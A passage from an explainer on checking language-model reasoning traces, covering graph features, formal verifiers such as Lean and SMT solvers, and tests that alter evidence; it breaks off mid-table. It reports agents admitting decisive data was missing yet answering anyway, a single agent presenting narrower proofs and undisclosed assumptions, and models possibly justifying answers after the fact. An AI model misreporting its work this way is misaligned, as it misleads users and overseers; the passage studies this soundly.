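One of the study's results suggests that hallucination leaves some trace in the graph. Hallucinated steps were about 7% more likely than correct ones to come before something they depended on. But every arrow originally runs forward, so this can happen only after the program merges repeated steps, and the measure may partly reflect repetition.

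Errors become much easier to find when the nodes hold content. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate each step of a puzzle solution into a standard form, such as "house 5: Bob". Ordinary code then placed each step in a tree and checked it against the puzzle's rules and everything established so far. When the code flagged a deduction as unsupported, human annotators agreed 78% of the time, compared with 9% for deductions flagged by a process reward model. The method needs a task with fixed rules and a finite set of possible solutions, so it could not check the outage trace.

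Li and colleagues also found that redundancy does little harm to the answer. Traces containing an invalid derivation had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with other traces of the same length on the same task. For traces that derived a result twice, the odds were almost unchanged, at 0.98 times. If the same holds outside puzzles, the fault that graph shape reveals best has little effect on correctness.

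### Patterns in correct and incorrect traces

Banfi and colleagues identified which nodes influenced CoT2Graph's predictions with a tool that hides parts of the graph and keeps the smallest set that preserves the prediction. For correct traces, the important nodes were mostly in the first 20–25% of steps, where the model planned and divided up the problem. For incorrect traces, the important nodes were nearer the middle and had many incoming arrows because they combined several lines of reasoning.

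These patterns are correlations, and the tool explains the classifier's behaviour, not the language model's. For example, a hard question might cause both an overloaded middle step and a wrong answer, in which case telling the model to merge fewer results at a time might make no difference.

The order of events can also be misleading. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that models propose hypotheses later in incorrect traces, on average 47% of the way through compared with 35% in correct ones. It suggests that models may start speculating after earlier attempts have failed, in which case late hypotheses would be a result of the failures, not their cause. In *AbductionBench* (2026), which covers eight models, backtracking and branching are more common around the middle of incorrect traces. The earliest warning is an unresolved contradiction, which is more common in incorrect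 traces from the first steps, but finding one requires reading the text.

Researchers also disagree about which shapes are good. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, report that geometric features of traces predict quality better than ordinary graph measures do. One such method places each step as a point in space according to its meaning, joins points that lie within a set distance of each other, and records how long any loops last as that distance grows. *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (2026) finds that longer-lasting loops are associated with correct answers. Its score ranks a correct trace above an incorrect one 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that better reasoning has a simpler shape. It builds its graphs from words that occur together,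 so it measures a different kind of complexity, and the two papers could both be right.

### Thought trees on coding tasks

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, tested tree features on programming tasks of controlled difficulty. Level 1 tasks use one program, and level 3 tasks chain three together. In CRUXEval the model predicts what a function will output, and in SAFIM it fills in a missing block of code. They trained a simple classifier on level 1 traces and tested it on all levels. Its accuracy of up to 89% sounds impressive, but Fang and colleagues also report how often the models were right, which allows a comparison with constant guessing:

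| Model and task | Answers correct | Always the common outcome | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, CRUXEval level 1 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1, CRUXEval level 3 | 79.3% | 79.3% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, SAFIM level 1 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1, SAFIM level 3 | 16.2% | 83.8% | 81% |
| QwQ-32B, CRUXEval level 1 | 82.6% | 82.6% | 89% |
| QwQ-32B, CRUXEval level 3 | 72.4% | 72.4% | 74% |
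| QwQ-32B, SAFIM level 1 | 48.9% | 51.1% | 79% |
| QwQ-32B, SAFIM level 3 | 9.4% | 90.7% | 71% |

The classifier clearly beats constant guessing on SAFIM level 1 and on QwQ's CRUXEval level 1 traces, but does worse on most of the other rows. Small differences mean little, because the classifier was tested on a fifth of the traces, while the baseline uses the shares of correct and incorrect traces in the full set. Another version, trained on all three levels, was 94% accurate on DeepSeek-R1's CRUXEval level 1 traces because it accepted all of them, so its F1 on the incorrect ones was 0.00.

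Only 10 of the 54 features describe the tree's structure. The others include length, range of vocabulary and labels for what each segment does. On SAFIM, length was the most important feature for both models, though removing the tree features did lower accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

Fang and colleagues then had the models retry some of the flagged tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 16 of 20 on CRUXEval level 1 but only 10 of 66 on level 3. The researchers retried only answers they already knew to be wrong. A user would not know which answers were wrong, so some retries would replace correct ones.

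### Testing whether abandoned steps cause errors

Separating cause from correlation requires changing the structure and seeing what happens to the answer. Feng, Kempe and colleagues did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) for the *failed-step fraction*, the share of steps in branches the model abandoned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew each trace as a graph and marked the abandoned steps.

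Feng and colleagues first compared 16 traces for each question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. For all ten models, in both mathematics and science, traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct. Choosing the trace with the lowest fraction from 64 candidates raised accuracy by about 5–13 percentage points on 30 competition problems. This result shows only that the measure predicts correctness, although they present it as causal evidence.

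Their second experiment comes closer. They took 240 traces that ended in wrong answers, cut each off after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue from there. They repeated this with the branch deleted or replaced by a short summary.

| Model | Branch | Correct with branch kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
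| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, and Feng and colleagues conclude that models don't fully disregard a failed attempt after abandoning it. They may well be right, but the choice of traces could explain part of the gain. Every trace was known to have gone wrong, so removing almost any stretch might help by letting the model restart from an earlier point. Deleting an equally long stretch that the model had not abandoned would test this. The edit also removes the branch's text, so the harm could come from a misleading idea in the branch rather than from the branching itself.

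### The same shape with the opposite conclusion

The outage trace has no abandoned branches, so its failed-step fraction is zero. It also has no repetition or overloaded steps. Feng and colleagues note that a trace can reach a wrong answer with every step marked successful, even when Claude recognises that the answer is wrong. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes how this can happen. In traces from a small model, errors often appeared early and spread through later steps that each followed sensibly from the last.

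Suppose the power supply was at fault. Changing "update" to "power failure" in step 4 then turns a false conclusion into a true one. If the arrows stay the same, so do all the node features, and CoT2Graph will give both versions the same score. Llama might remove the arrow from step 3 because that step no longer leads to the new conclusion, but it would then have detected the change by reading the text, which the graph was supposed to make unnecessary.

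The graph also leaves out E3 and E4 because they never appear in the trace. Its shape can therefore be the same whether the model neglected decisive evidence or had none.

How well the flow of reasoning steps tracks human ratings depends on the task. In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) combine a measure of how smoothly steps follow one another with an entailment check against the evidence. They compared each part with human ratings, using a rank correlation where 0 means no relation. On the logic problems in ProofWriter, the smoothness measure scored 0.21 and the evidence check 0.14. On EntailmentBank, where explanations are built from stated facts, the smoothness measure scored 0.03 and the evidence check 0.17.

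## Translating steps into a form a program can check

Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite puzzle solutions in a standard form that ordinary code could check. Other verifiers extend this approach to arithmetic, logic, and questions about documents and tables. They typically work in four stages:

1. A language model translates the question and the evidence into formal statements.
2. It translates each step in the same way and lists the premises the step uses.
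3. A deterministic program, which always gives the same verdict for the same input, checks what it can. It might recalculate a sum, confirm that each premise appears earlier in the trace, or test whether one statement follows from others.
4. A language model judges whatever is left.

### From text to verdict

The table shows the process for step 2 of the outage trace and for the false variant about every failed server, where s stands for the server in E3.

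| Stage | Arithmetic step | Logical step |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "The outage came two days later" | "Every server that failed had the update" |
| Evidence | update_day = 10; outage_day = 12 | failed(s); not updated(s) |
| Translated step | gap = outage_day − update_day; claimed result 2 | For every x, if failed(x) then updated(x) |
| Check | 12 − 10 = 2 | The step requires updated(s), which the evidence rules out |
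| Verdict | Correct | Contradicted |

The arithmetic check accepts "two days", which exact matching would reject. But subtracting day numbers works only because both dates fall in March. For an outage on 2 April, the same expression would give −8, so the translator would have to use full dates.

An SMT solver can do the logical check. This program tries to work out whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. If the evidence and the step can't both be true, the evidence contradicts the step. If the evidence and the *negation* of the step can't both be true, the evidence entails the step. If both combinations are possible, the evidence neither entails nor contradicts the step.

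A solver can check steps against the evidence only if the evidence is consistent. Suppose the update is dated 10 March in one log and 11 March in another, and the translator records both dates as facts. Contradictory facts logically entail every statement, so the solver would find that the evidence both entails and contradicts every step.

Many sound steps don't follow from the evidence alone, because writers leave out what readers already know. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a method that translates each step into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists". If a step doesn't follow from what the method has already established, the method tries to generate premises that would support it. One example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The context limits the benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent,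 but doesn't give Charlie's age. The method adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Charlie is therefore at most 18, so he qualifies.

In that example, *VeriCoT* marks each premise as coming from the question, the context or common sense. If step 3 of the outage trace were marked as common sense, an auditor would see from the label that no record supports it.

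### VeryTrace

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, designed a small language for reasoning traces, with four types of step:

| Type | Content | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| ASSUME | A premise from the problem | Language model |
| COMPUTE | An expression and its claimed result | Code where possible, otherwise a language model |
| DEDUCE | Premises, an inference schema and a claim | Language model |
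| CONCLUDE | The final answer | Language model |

An inference schema is a standard pattern of argument. The language's schemas are conjunction, transitivity, modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B), and "direct deduction", for inferences that fit none of the others. Every step lists its premises by number, and code checks that each premise appears earlier in the trace. Code also checks any constraint that the translator managed to write as an expression, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a certain square.

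A translator that has read the trace might leave out a constraint that the trace violates. To prevent this, one model call extracts the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question alone, and a later call translates the trace. Zhong and colleagues found that this separation helped in mathematics and planning but slightly lowered accuracy on questions about family relationships.

The separation is also incomplete, because the prompt for the later call includes an instruction to add any further assumptions the model finds in the trace. The audit then checks whether each assumption is consistent with the context, which is a weaker test than checking whether the context supports it. Step 3 of the outage trace is consistent with all four items of evidence, so it could pass.

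When a check fails, the model that wrote the trace receives a description of the error and tries again, for up to five rounds. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, on 300 robot route-planning tasks, and on CLUTRR, a set of questions about how two people in a story are related. The table compares final accuracy with no checking and with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers its own checking questions.

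| Task | Model | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Planning | Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7% | 13.7% | 36.3% |
| Planning | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Kinship | Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7% | 44.0% | 61.7% |
| Kinship | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

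Llama's gains are hard to interpret because Qwen3-Next Thinking, a much stronger model, translated and audited its traces. Qwen's own results are a fairer test, since the same model produced, translated and audited the traces. On AIME, Qwen solved 25 problems with no checking, 26 with Chain-of-Verification and 27 with VeryTrace. VeryTrace's gain over no checking was much larger in planning. On kinship questions, it did no better than Chain-of-Verification.

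Zhong and colleagues also replaced the code that checks calculations and constraints with more language-model audits. Qwen's AIME score fell to 83.3%, the same as with no checking. In planning, its average across three difficulty levels fell only from about 90% to 87%, compared with 60% without checking. Most of the planning gain therefore seems to come from writing the steps in a fixed format and retrying after errors. The code helped more on the harder planning tasks.

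Code can check much less of a model's reasoning when the steps depend on meaning rather than calculation. In VeryTrace, code handled 80.7% of calculation checks on AIME but only 2.8% on kinship questions, where an LLM judge did almost all the checking by reading well-organised input. Most of the outage trace resembles the kinship questions more than the AIME problems.

VeryTrace, used as a standalone verifier, accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones on the grade-school part of Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, for a balanced F1 of about 0.89. Those problems are the easiest in the benchmark.

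### NSF-CoT

VeryTrace checks each deduction against the premises that the translator listed, which may not be the facts the model used. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, score the two separately. Their method translates the context and each step into simple logical statements and estimates which facts the model relied on when it wrote the step. An SMT solver, combined with an LLM judge of entailment, then helps to produce three scores:

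- **Groundedness:** the full context supports the step.
- **Validity:** the facts the model relied on support the step.
- **Utility:** the step helps to reach the final answer.

If a model wrote step 2 of the outage trace while relying only on E2, the date of the outage, the step would be grounded but not valid, because the two-day gap also depends on E1. Validity in this sense depends on what influenced the model, so it partly measures process faithfulness.

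The method then combines the three scores into one faithfulness score, which can hide the differences between them. A low score could mean that the documents don't support a step, or that they support it but the model wrote it for other reasons. The user would need a source in the first case, but the claim may be fine in the second.

Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT consistently outperformed causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioural monitoring on two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and QASC, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Those methods mainly test how a model arrives at its answer, so the results don't show that adding a logic solver makes a better grounding check than an ordinary entailment model.

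### Exact checks in iGSM

A step can have correct arithmetic and still use the wrong quantities. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) could detect this exactly in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* because they used iGSM, a set of grade-school problems that a program generates along with every quantity and dependency. The traces follow a fixed format, so no language model has to translate them.

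In one iGSM problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine) and 21 salivary glands, and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. The number of organs per manatee is 21 + 18 = 16, because iGSM uses arithmetic modulo 23, which subtracts 23 from any sum that reaches 23 or more. A model that added the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea would also write 21 + 18 = 16. An arithmetic check would accept this step, but the iGSM checker rejects it because the number of manatees is not an input to organs per manatee.

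Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems requiring up to 15 operations and tested them on problems requiring up to 23. Among the correct answers from a model trained only on valid traces, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations. At 23 operations, 31.6% did. About half of these invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic, and only a comparison with the problem's dependencies revealed the error.

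The 31.6% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary arithmetic. With only 23 possible values, two quantities often share a value by chance, and multiplying by zero hides any earlier mistake. These two effects explain 353 of the 377 correct answers in which the checker caught a step that used the wrong inputs.

The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. In the mildest version, they shuffled the tokens in the first 10% of each trace's sentences, rounded up to whole sentences, which scrambled about 21% of all tokens. Other models learned from traces that belonged to a different problem, or gave answers with no trace.

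| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained with 10% shuffling matched the clean model's accuracy, although none of its traces passed verification. Without any trace, accuracy at 20 operations was only 18%, so the traces were still useful. A failed formal check therefore doesn't show that the written steps did nothing for the model. However, the checker rejects a whole trace for one unreadable sentence, and this model had learned to write a scrambled opening followed by well-formed sentences.

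The model with traces from another problem answered 82% of the easier problems correctly while writing irrelevant steps. This is less surprising given that the model with no trace answered 88% correctly. Most of these problems were short enough to solve without writing anything down.

Even this checker ignores which operation combines two quantities, so a trace that adds where it should subtract can still pass. At 23 operations, 1,735 of the clean model's traces passed, and 109 of those ended in a wrong answer. Puduppully and colleagues caution that results from small models on synthetic problems don't transfer directly to frontier models.

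### Proofs built on recorded evidence

A proof assistant checks every part of an argument, including the operations. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, people or models write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, applies Lean to questions about tables:

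1. A language model translates the question into a Lean statement with a blank for the answer.
2. A model calls tools to look up cells or compute totals. The program running the tools issues a record of each result, which the model cannot create itself.
3. Rules prepared in advance for each table connect its cells to claims about the world. For example, a value in the row labelled "Alabama" becomes a fact about Alabama.
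4. The model fills in the answer and proposes a proof.
5. If the kernel accepts the proof, the system marks the answer VERIFIED. Otherwise the model tries again, and the system abstains if it runs out of attempts.

Ren proves two theorems about this design. One of them, "No unsupported VERIFIED outputs", covers answers whose Lean file uses only permitted axioms (axioms are statements Lean accepts without proof). For these answers, every observation the proof depends on must come from a recorded tool call, and every other axiom must come from Lean's core, the system's fixed library or the rules for that table. The main program does not run the separate script that checks the list of axioms, so an auditor who wants the full guarantee has to run it afterwards.

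The other theorem, "No deductive errors", states that every inference accepted as part of a VERIFIED answer passes Lean's kernel under the declared axioms, which is close to a description of what the kernel does.

Both theorems assume that the kernel, the library, the table rules and the program that runs the tools are correct. They don't cover a Lean statement that misrepresents the question, a table rule with the wrong meaning, or corrupted data that passes the program's validation. No mistake by the language models can affect the theorems, because the models can't add axioms.

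Ren tested the system on 120 questions that an automated pipeline had selected as unambiguous. With Lean statements prepared in advance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 120 correctly, compared with 114 when it had the same tools but no Lean. When Sonnet had to translate the questions into Lean itself, it got 101 right. Of the other 19, it read five in a different but defensible way, and the benchmark's answer was wrong for two. It abstained or gave up on eight. The remaining four were wrong answers marked VERIFIED, an error rate of 3.3% across all 120 questions.

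Ren gives a rate of 1.7% for Claude Opus, but Opus reran only the nine questions on which Sonnet had mistranslated, given up or failed to finish. The figure is therefore correct only if Opus would have made no new mistakes on the other 111.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

In the four wrong answers, Lean correctly proved a statement that didn't match the question:

| Question | Translation error | VERIFIED answer | Correct answer |
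|---|---|---|---|
| Average market value of the top 5 oil and gas companies | Dropped "top 5" | 241.6 | 276.06 |
| Number of hurricanes in September | Required an exact match with "September", though entries include the year | 9 | 19 |
| Gap in total goals between the top forward and the top midfielder | Used league goals | 6 | 7 |
| Average prominence of peaks of at least 3,000 m in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Dropped the country | 2,345.8 | 2,606.25 |

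In the last case, the translator's notes recorded a filter for the country, but the Lean statement omitted it. Ren suggests comparing the notes with the statement automatically. This would catch that error but not the one in the first case, where both used an ordinary average.

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that the kernel checks proofs but not whether the statements express the intended claims, so someone still has to compare each statement with the original text. Translation quality is also hard to measure automatically. When Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate VeryTrace's translations from 1 to 10, the average was 7.72 where the verifier reached the right verdict and 7.55 where it didn't. That difference is too small for the ratings to be much use as a warning of wrong verdicts.

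In the outage trace, the verdict on step 4 depends entirely on how someone translates "the update caused the outage":

| Translation | Added premise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| caused(update, outage) | None | Neither proved nor refuted |
| caused(update, outage) | An update can bring down only servers that have it | Contradicted by E3 |
| caused(update, outage) | An outage within a week of an update is caused by it | Proved |
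| update_day < outage_day | None | Proved |

The solver is right every time, but the last translation replaces "caused" with "came before", and 10 is less than 12, so the step passes. A translator could easily make this mistake, because the evidence contains dates but no formal relation for causes. Ren's system should abstain from a claim about causes because it has no table rule for them, but it could prove a statement about dates.

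The third translation also shows why a proof can't reveal neglected evidence by itself. The added premise and the two dates are enough to prove the conclusion, so the proof stays valid whatever else the evidence set contains. E3 would matter only if the translator also included the premise about updated servers. The statements would then contradict one another, and a solver that checked for consistency would report the contradiction.

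*KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, reduces the risk of mistranslation by comparing each Lean statement with the printed text before trying to prove it. In three papers with published corrections, it found every published error at the step identified in the correction. The same model working as a single agent with Lean also found those errors, but it reported proofs of statements narrower than the papers' and assumed inputs without disclosing them. This comparison is still a judgement about meaning, and 42 results from seven papers are too few to estimate how often it fails.

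Even a perfect translation leaves the evidence unchecked. *PRIME* (2026) describes a system that authorises a conclusion when the recorded evidence meets set requirements, without testing whether the observations are correct. The same limit applies to Ren's system. In one test, Ren changed Egypt's population in a table to 12 and left Yemen's at about 25 million. With ordinary tools, Sonnet looked up both numbers but still answered that Egypt had more people in all three runs. The Lean system answered Yemen each time and marked the answer VERIFIED. The table supports that answer, but Egypt actually has more people.

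## Changing the evidence to see whether the reasoning follows

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer about Egypt and Yemen contradicted the table Ren had altered, so the answer evidently came from what the model had learned in training. The model would presumably have given the same answer with the original table, and a grounding check would have accepted it because that table supported it.

*Support* is a relation between two texts, the evidence and the step. *Dependence* is about how the model produces the step. A step depends on an item of evidence if changing that item would change the step. A model can cite a document that supports a step and still write the step from memory. A step can also depend on evidence that doesn't support it, as step 4 of the outage trace may depend on the two dates.

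Reading a single trace can't establish that a model's answer depends on the evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove this by imagining two models that write the same trace, word for word. If the evidence changed, one model would change its answer and the other would not. A verifier that reads only the trace receives the same input in both cases, so it must give both models the same score. Telling them apart requires changing the evidence and running the models again.

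If someone changes the installation date in E1 to 8 March and reruns the outage question, step 1 should give the 8th and step 2 a gap of four days. Deleting E3 and E4 would probably leave the trace unchanged, but so would deleting the irrelevant disk log, so using deletion to find neglected evidence also requires a list of the evidence that matters.

### Replacing one premise

Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, tests individual steps on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. One puzzle includes the premises "bunpuses are belnuses" and "Rex is a bunpus". A model can't know anything about bunpuses from its training, so it has to use the premises. The audit works as follows:

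1. The model solves the puzzle, and a program reduces each step's conclusion to a standard form, such as is(rex, belnus).
2. The program picks a premise and replaces its category with a new word, so that "bunpuses are belnuses" becomes "bunpuses are zqbelnuses". It makes the same replacement in all the other premises to keep the chain intact.
3. As a control, it rewords the original premise without changing the meaning, for example from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y".
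4. The model solves both versions from scratch. A step counts as dependent on the premise if its conclusion changes with the new word but not with the rewording.

Nakamura ran the audit on GPT-4o with 50 puzzles and compared the results with each puzzle's known proof. The audit found 150 of 183 dependencies and raised 39 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.806. A method that solved each puzzle five times and looked for agreement scored 0.343, but this is a weak comparison because agreement doesn't show which premise a step uses. Comparing the text of the steps before and after replacing a premise scored 0.787, so the standard form adds little to the benefit of changing the premise.

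All 33 missed dependencies involved premises that introduce an individual, such as "Rex is a bunpus". If the program replaces "bunpus" with "zqbunpus" everywhere, Rex becomes a zqbunpus and zqbunpuses are belnuses, so Rex is still a belnus. The check misses the dependency because the conclusion stays the same, even though the step needs the premise.

This blind spot also explains why Nakamura reports "right answer, wrong reasoning" in 66% of correctly solved puzzles, meaning that at least one step did not respond to a premise it needed. Every one of those cases involved a premise that introduces an individual. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 49 out of 50. Both rates reflect the audit's limits more than either model's reasoning.

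Changing the word in only one premise would break the chain and reveal the missing dependencies. It also affects every later step, so Nakamura added a filter for these later changes. The combined method had an F1 of 0.819, only slightly better than the original method.

Of the 39 false alarms, 36 occurred because GPT-4o's output varied by chance between runs, even at the setting meant to make it most repeatable. Running each version three times and taking the majority result should remove many of these false alarms.

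The audit would be harder to apply to the outage trace. E3 has no single category to rename, and an invented word in a maintenance log might itself change how the model reasons. Even on ProntoQA, the program could not parse about a tenth of the results. Counting every unscored case as a failure lowers the F1 to 0.703.

### Removing the cited passages

A model may also state a step with more confidence than its sources justify. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) has a model write each step as a claim with the passages it cites and, optionally, its confidence. A separate verifier model then estimates the probability that the text establishes the claim, once with the cited passages and once with their contents blanked out.

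The method compares these probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a probability p is from a baseline q. In bits, it is

KL(p, q) = p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The audit calculates two amounts:

required bits = KL(claimed confidence, probability without the passages)

observed bits = KL(probability with the passages, probability without them)

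A step is overclaimed if the observed bits fall short of the required bits. Suppose the model cites evidence items E1 and E2 for the claim that the update caused the outage, and states a confidence of 0.95. The verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.5 without the two items and 0.7 with them. The items supply fewer bits than a confidence of 0.95 requires, so the step is overclaimed.

required = 0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.5) ≈ 0.71 bits

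observed = 0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.12 bits

The two dates supply about a sixth of the information needed to justify the claimed confidence, so the step is overclaimed.

When the claimed confidence and the probability with the passages both exceed the baseline, a step passes exactly when the probability with the passages is at least as high as the claimed confidence. The baseline then changes the size of any shortfall but not whether the step passes. This step would also fail with a baseline of 0.1 or 0.6, because its probability with the passages is 0.7 and its claimed confidence is 0.95.

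Removing the passages matters more when a claim is common knowledge. If the claim's probability is 0.99 with or without the source, the source contributes zero observed bits, and a claimed confidence of 0.9 fails the audit. This failure shows that the citation adds nothing, though the claim itself may be correct.

KL divergence also doesn't show whether the passages raised or lowered the probability. If they lowered it from 0.5 to 0.02, the observed amount would be 0.86 bits, which is enough for the claim to pass even though the passages contradict it. Karim and colleagues' verifier also labels each step as entailed or contradicted, and catching the error would depend on that label.

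In tests, traces that passed the audit were more likely to have correct answers. When Mistral-7B had to recall a value across 2,048 tokens of other text, it was right in 99.5% of the traces that passed and 63.7% of those the audit flagged. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, Llama-3.1-8B was right in 81–83% of the traces that passed and 59–62% of those flagged. However, only 21–25% of the QuALITY traces passed, so the audit flagged many traces with correct answers.

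These results don't show that removing the passages helped separate the traces. The tests used a confidence threshold of 0.75, and on QuALITY the average probability with no evidence was about 0.04. Passing therefore depended mainly on whether the verifier gave the claim a probability of at least 0.75 with the evidence present. An ordinary entailment check with the same threshold might have separated the traces about as well.

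The method of removal can also affect the result, because a visible placeholder reveals to the verifier that something is missing. On QuALITY, Karim and colleagues also tried deleting the passages, masking them with text of the same length, and removing all the evidence. A trace had to pass under every method.

The audit never reruns the model that wrote the trace. It measures how much the passages matter to the verifier, so it tests support more strictly but doesn't directly test whether the model relied on them. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass with a justification it made up after reaching its answer.

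### Withdrawing or reversing the data

Zhang and Li altered the data for whole tasks. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. An agent receives the data files, writes and runs code to analyse them, and picks an answer.

For each question, the researchers chose in advance a statistic that determines the answer. They then edited the data in three ways and recalculated the statistic to confirm the effect. One question was which gene marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7.

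| Version | Edit | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 |
| Harmless edit | Shuffle the cells and genes; rename the donors | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |

The files must not reveal the edit in any other way. During development, one agent detected a swap from a file name in the header of a compressed file. Zhang and Li therefore standardised every version, including the original, with the same program.

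The Claude agents' answers agreed 98% of the time after harmless edits, the same rate as when the agents were simply run again. When the decisive evidence was missing, the agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. When the data pointed to a different answer, they gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%.

The last column of the table below gives *evidence-grounded accuracy*. An answer counts only if the agent is correct on the original data, follows the reversed data, and, when the data is withdrawn, either changes its answer or states that the data can't settle the question.

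| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with no data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

Opus, Sonnet and Sol earned exactly as much credit after the withdrawal as with no data. Haiku had the lowest accuracy but the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it changed answers after the withdrawal without stating that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to state that something was missing, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

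Agents often wrote that the evidence was gone and answered anyway. With PECAM1 deleted, Opus reported that the gene was "not in the dataset's gene list" and then chose it as "the only option left". In 35% of runs on withdrawn data, the Claude agents stated that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

An LLM judge, Opus 5.5, did not correct for this. It was given the agent's analysis and the official answer, but not told that the data had changed. It scored a run that followed the reversed data above one that didn't in only 11% of comparisons. This rose to 82% after Zhang and Li told it that matching the official answer wasn't enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer. The traces therefore contained useful signs of dependence on the data, though they couldn't prove it.

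### When an unchanged answer is reasonable

When one piece of evidence is deleted, the remaining evidence can still justify the same answer. Without E3 in the outage evidence, a careful model would still doubt that the update was to blame, because of the voltage drop in E4. An agent without data on PECAM1 can rule out the other three genes, which are known markers of other cell types. Two GPT-5.6 Terra runs fit this explanation, since they kept PECAM1 after its data were deleted but switched to PAX7 when the data were reversed. About one in five of the Claude agents' correct runs showed the same pattern.

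The multiple-choice format encourages elimination because it forces the agent to choose. When Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents' credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. The agents never chose this option with the original data, so adding it didn't make them needlessly cautious.

Sound background knowledge can also justify ignoring the data. In one reversed dataset, a gene for the light-sensitive pigment in rod cells was most active in cone cells. Sonnet wrote that the column "looks mis-annotated" and kept the textbook answer, as a biologist might well do. However, most runs that kept the original answer mentioned no conflict, so a reader could not judge whether keeping it was sensible.

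To find out how much background knowledge mattered, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. The Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27% without data, but only from 94% to 91% with data. When the data was reversed, the agents followed it in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but had often relied on their knowledge of the genes instead. The codes also removed other clues in the names, so background knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

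A changed answer can also be misleading, because it may have changed by chance. On four synthetic genetics problems, repeated runs of the Claude agents on identical data agreed only 47% of the time. When Zhang and Li reversed the data, 53% of the answers changed as they should have. With so much random variation, a single failure to follow the evidence means very little. Answers to the 18 BAISBench questions were much more stable, so those results are easier to trust, but 18 questions are too few to represent scientific work in general.

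### What the tests cost

An ordinary support check needs about one model call per step. Tests that change the evidence need several times as many:

| Test | Example | Calls or runs |
|---|---|---|
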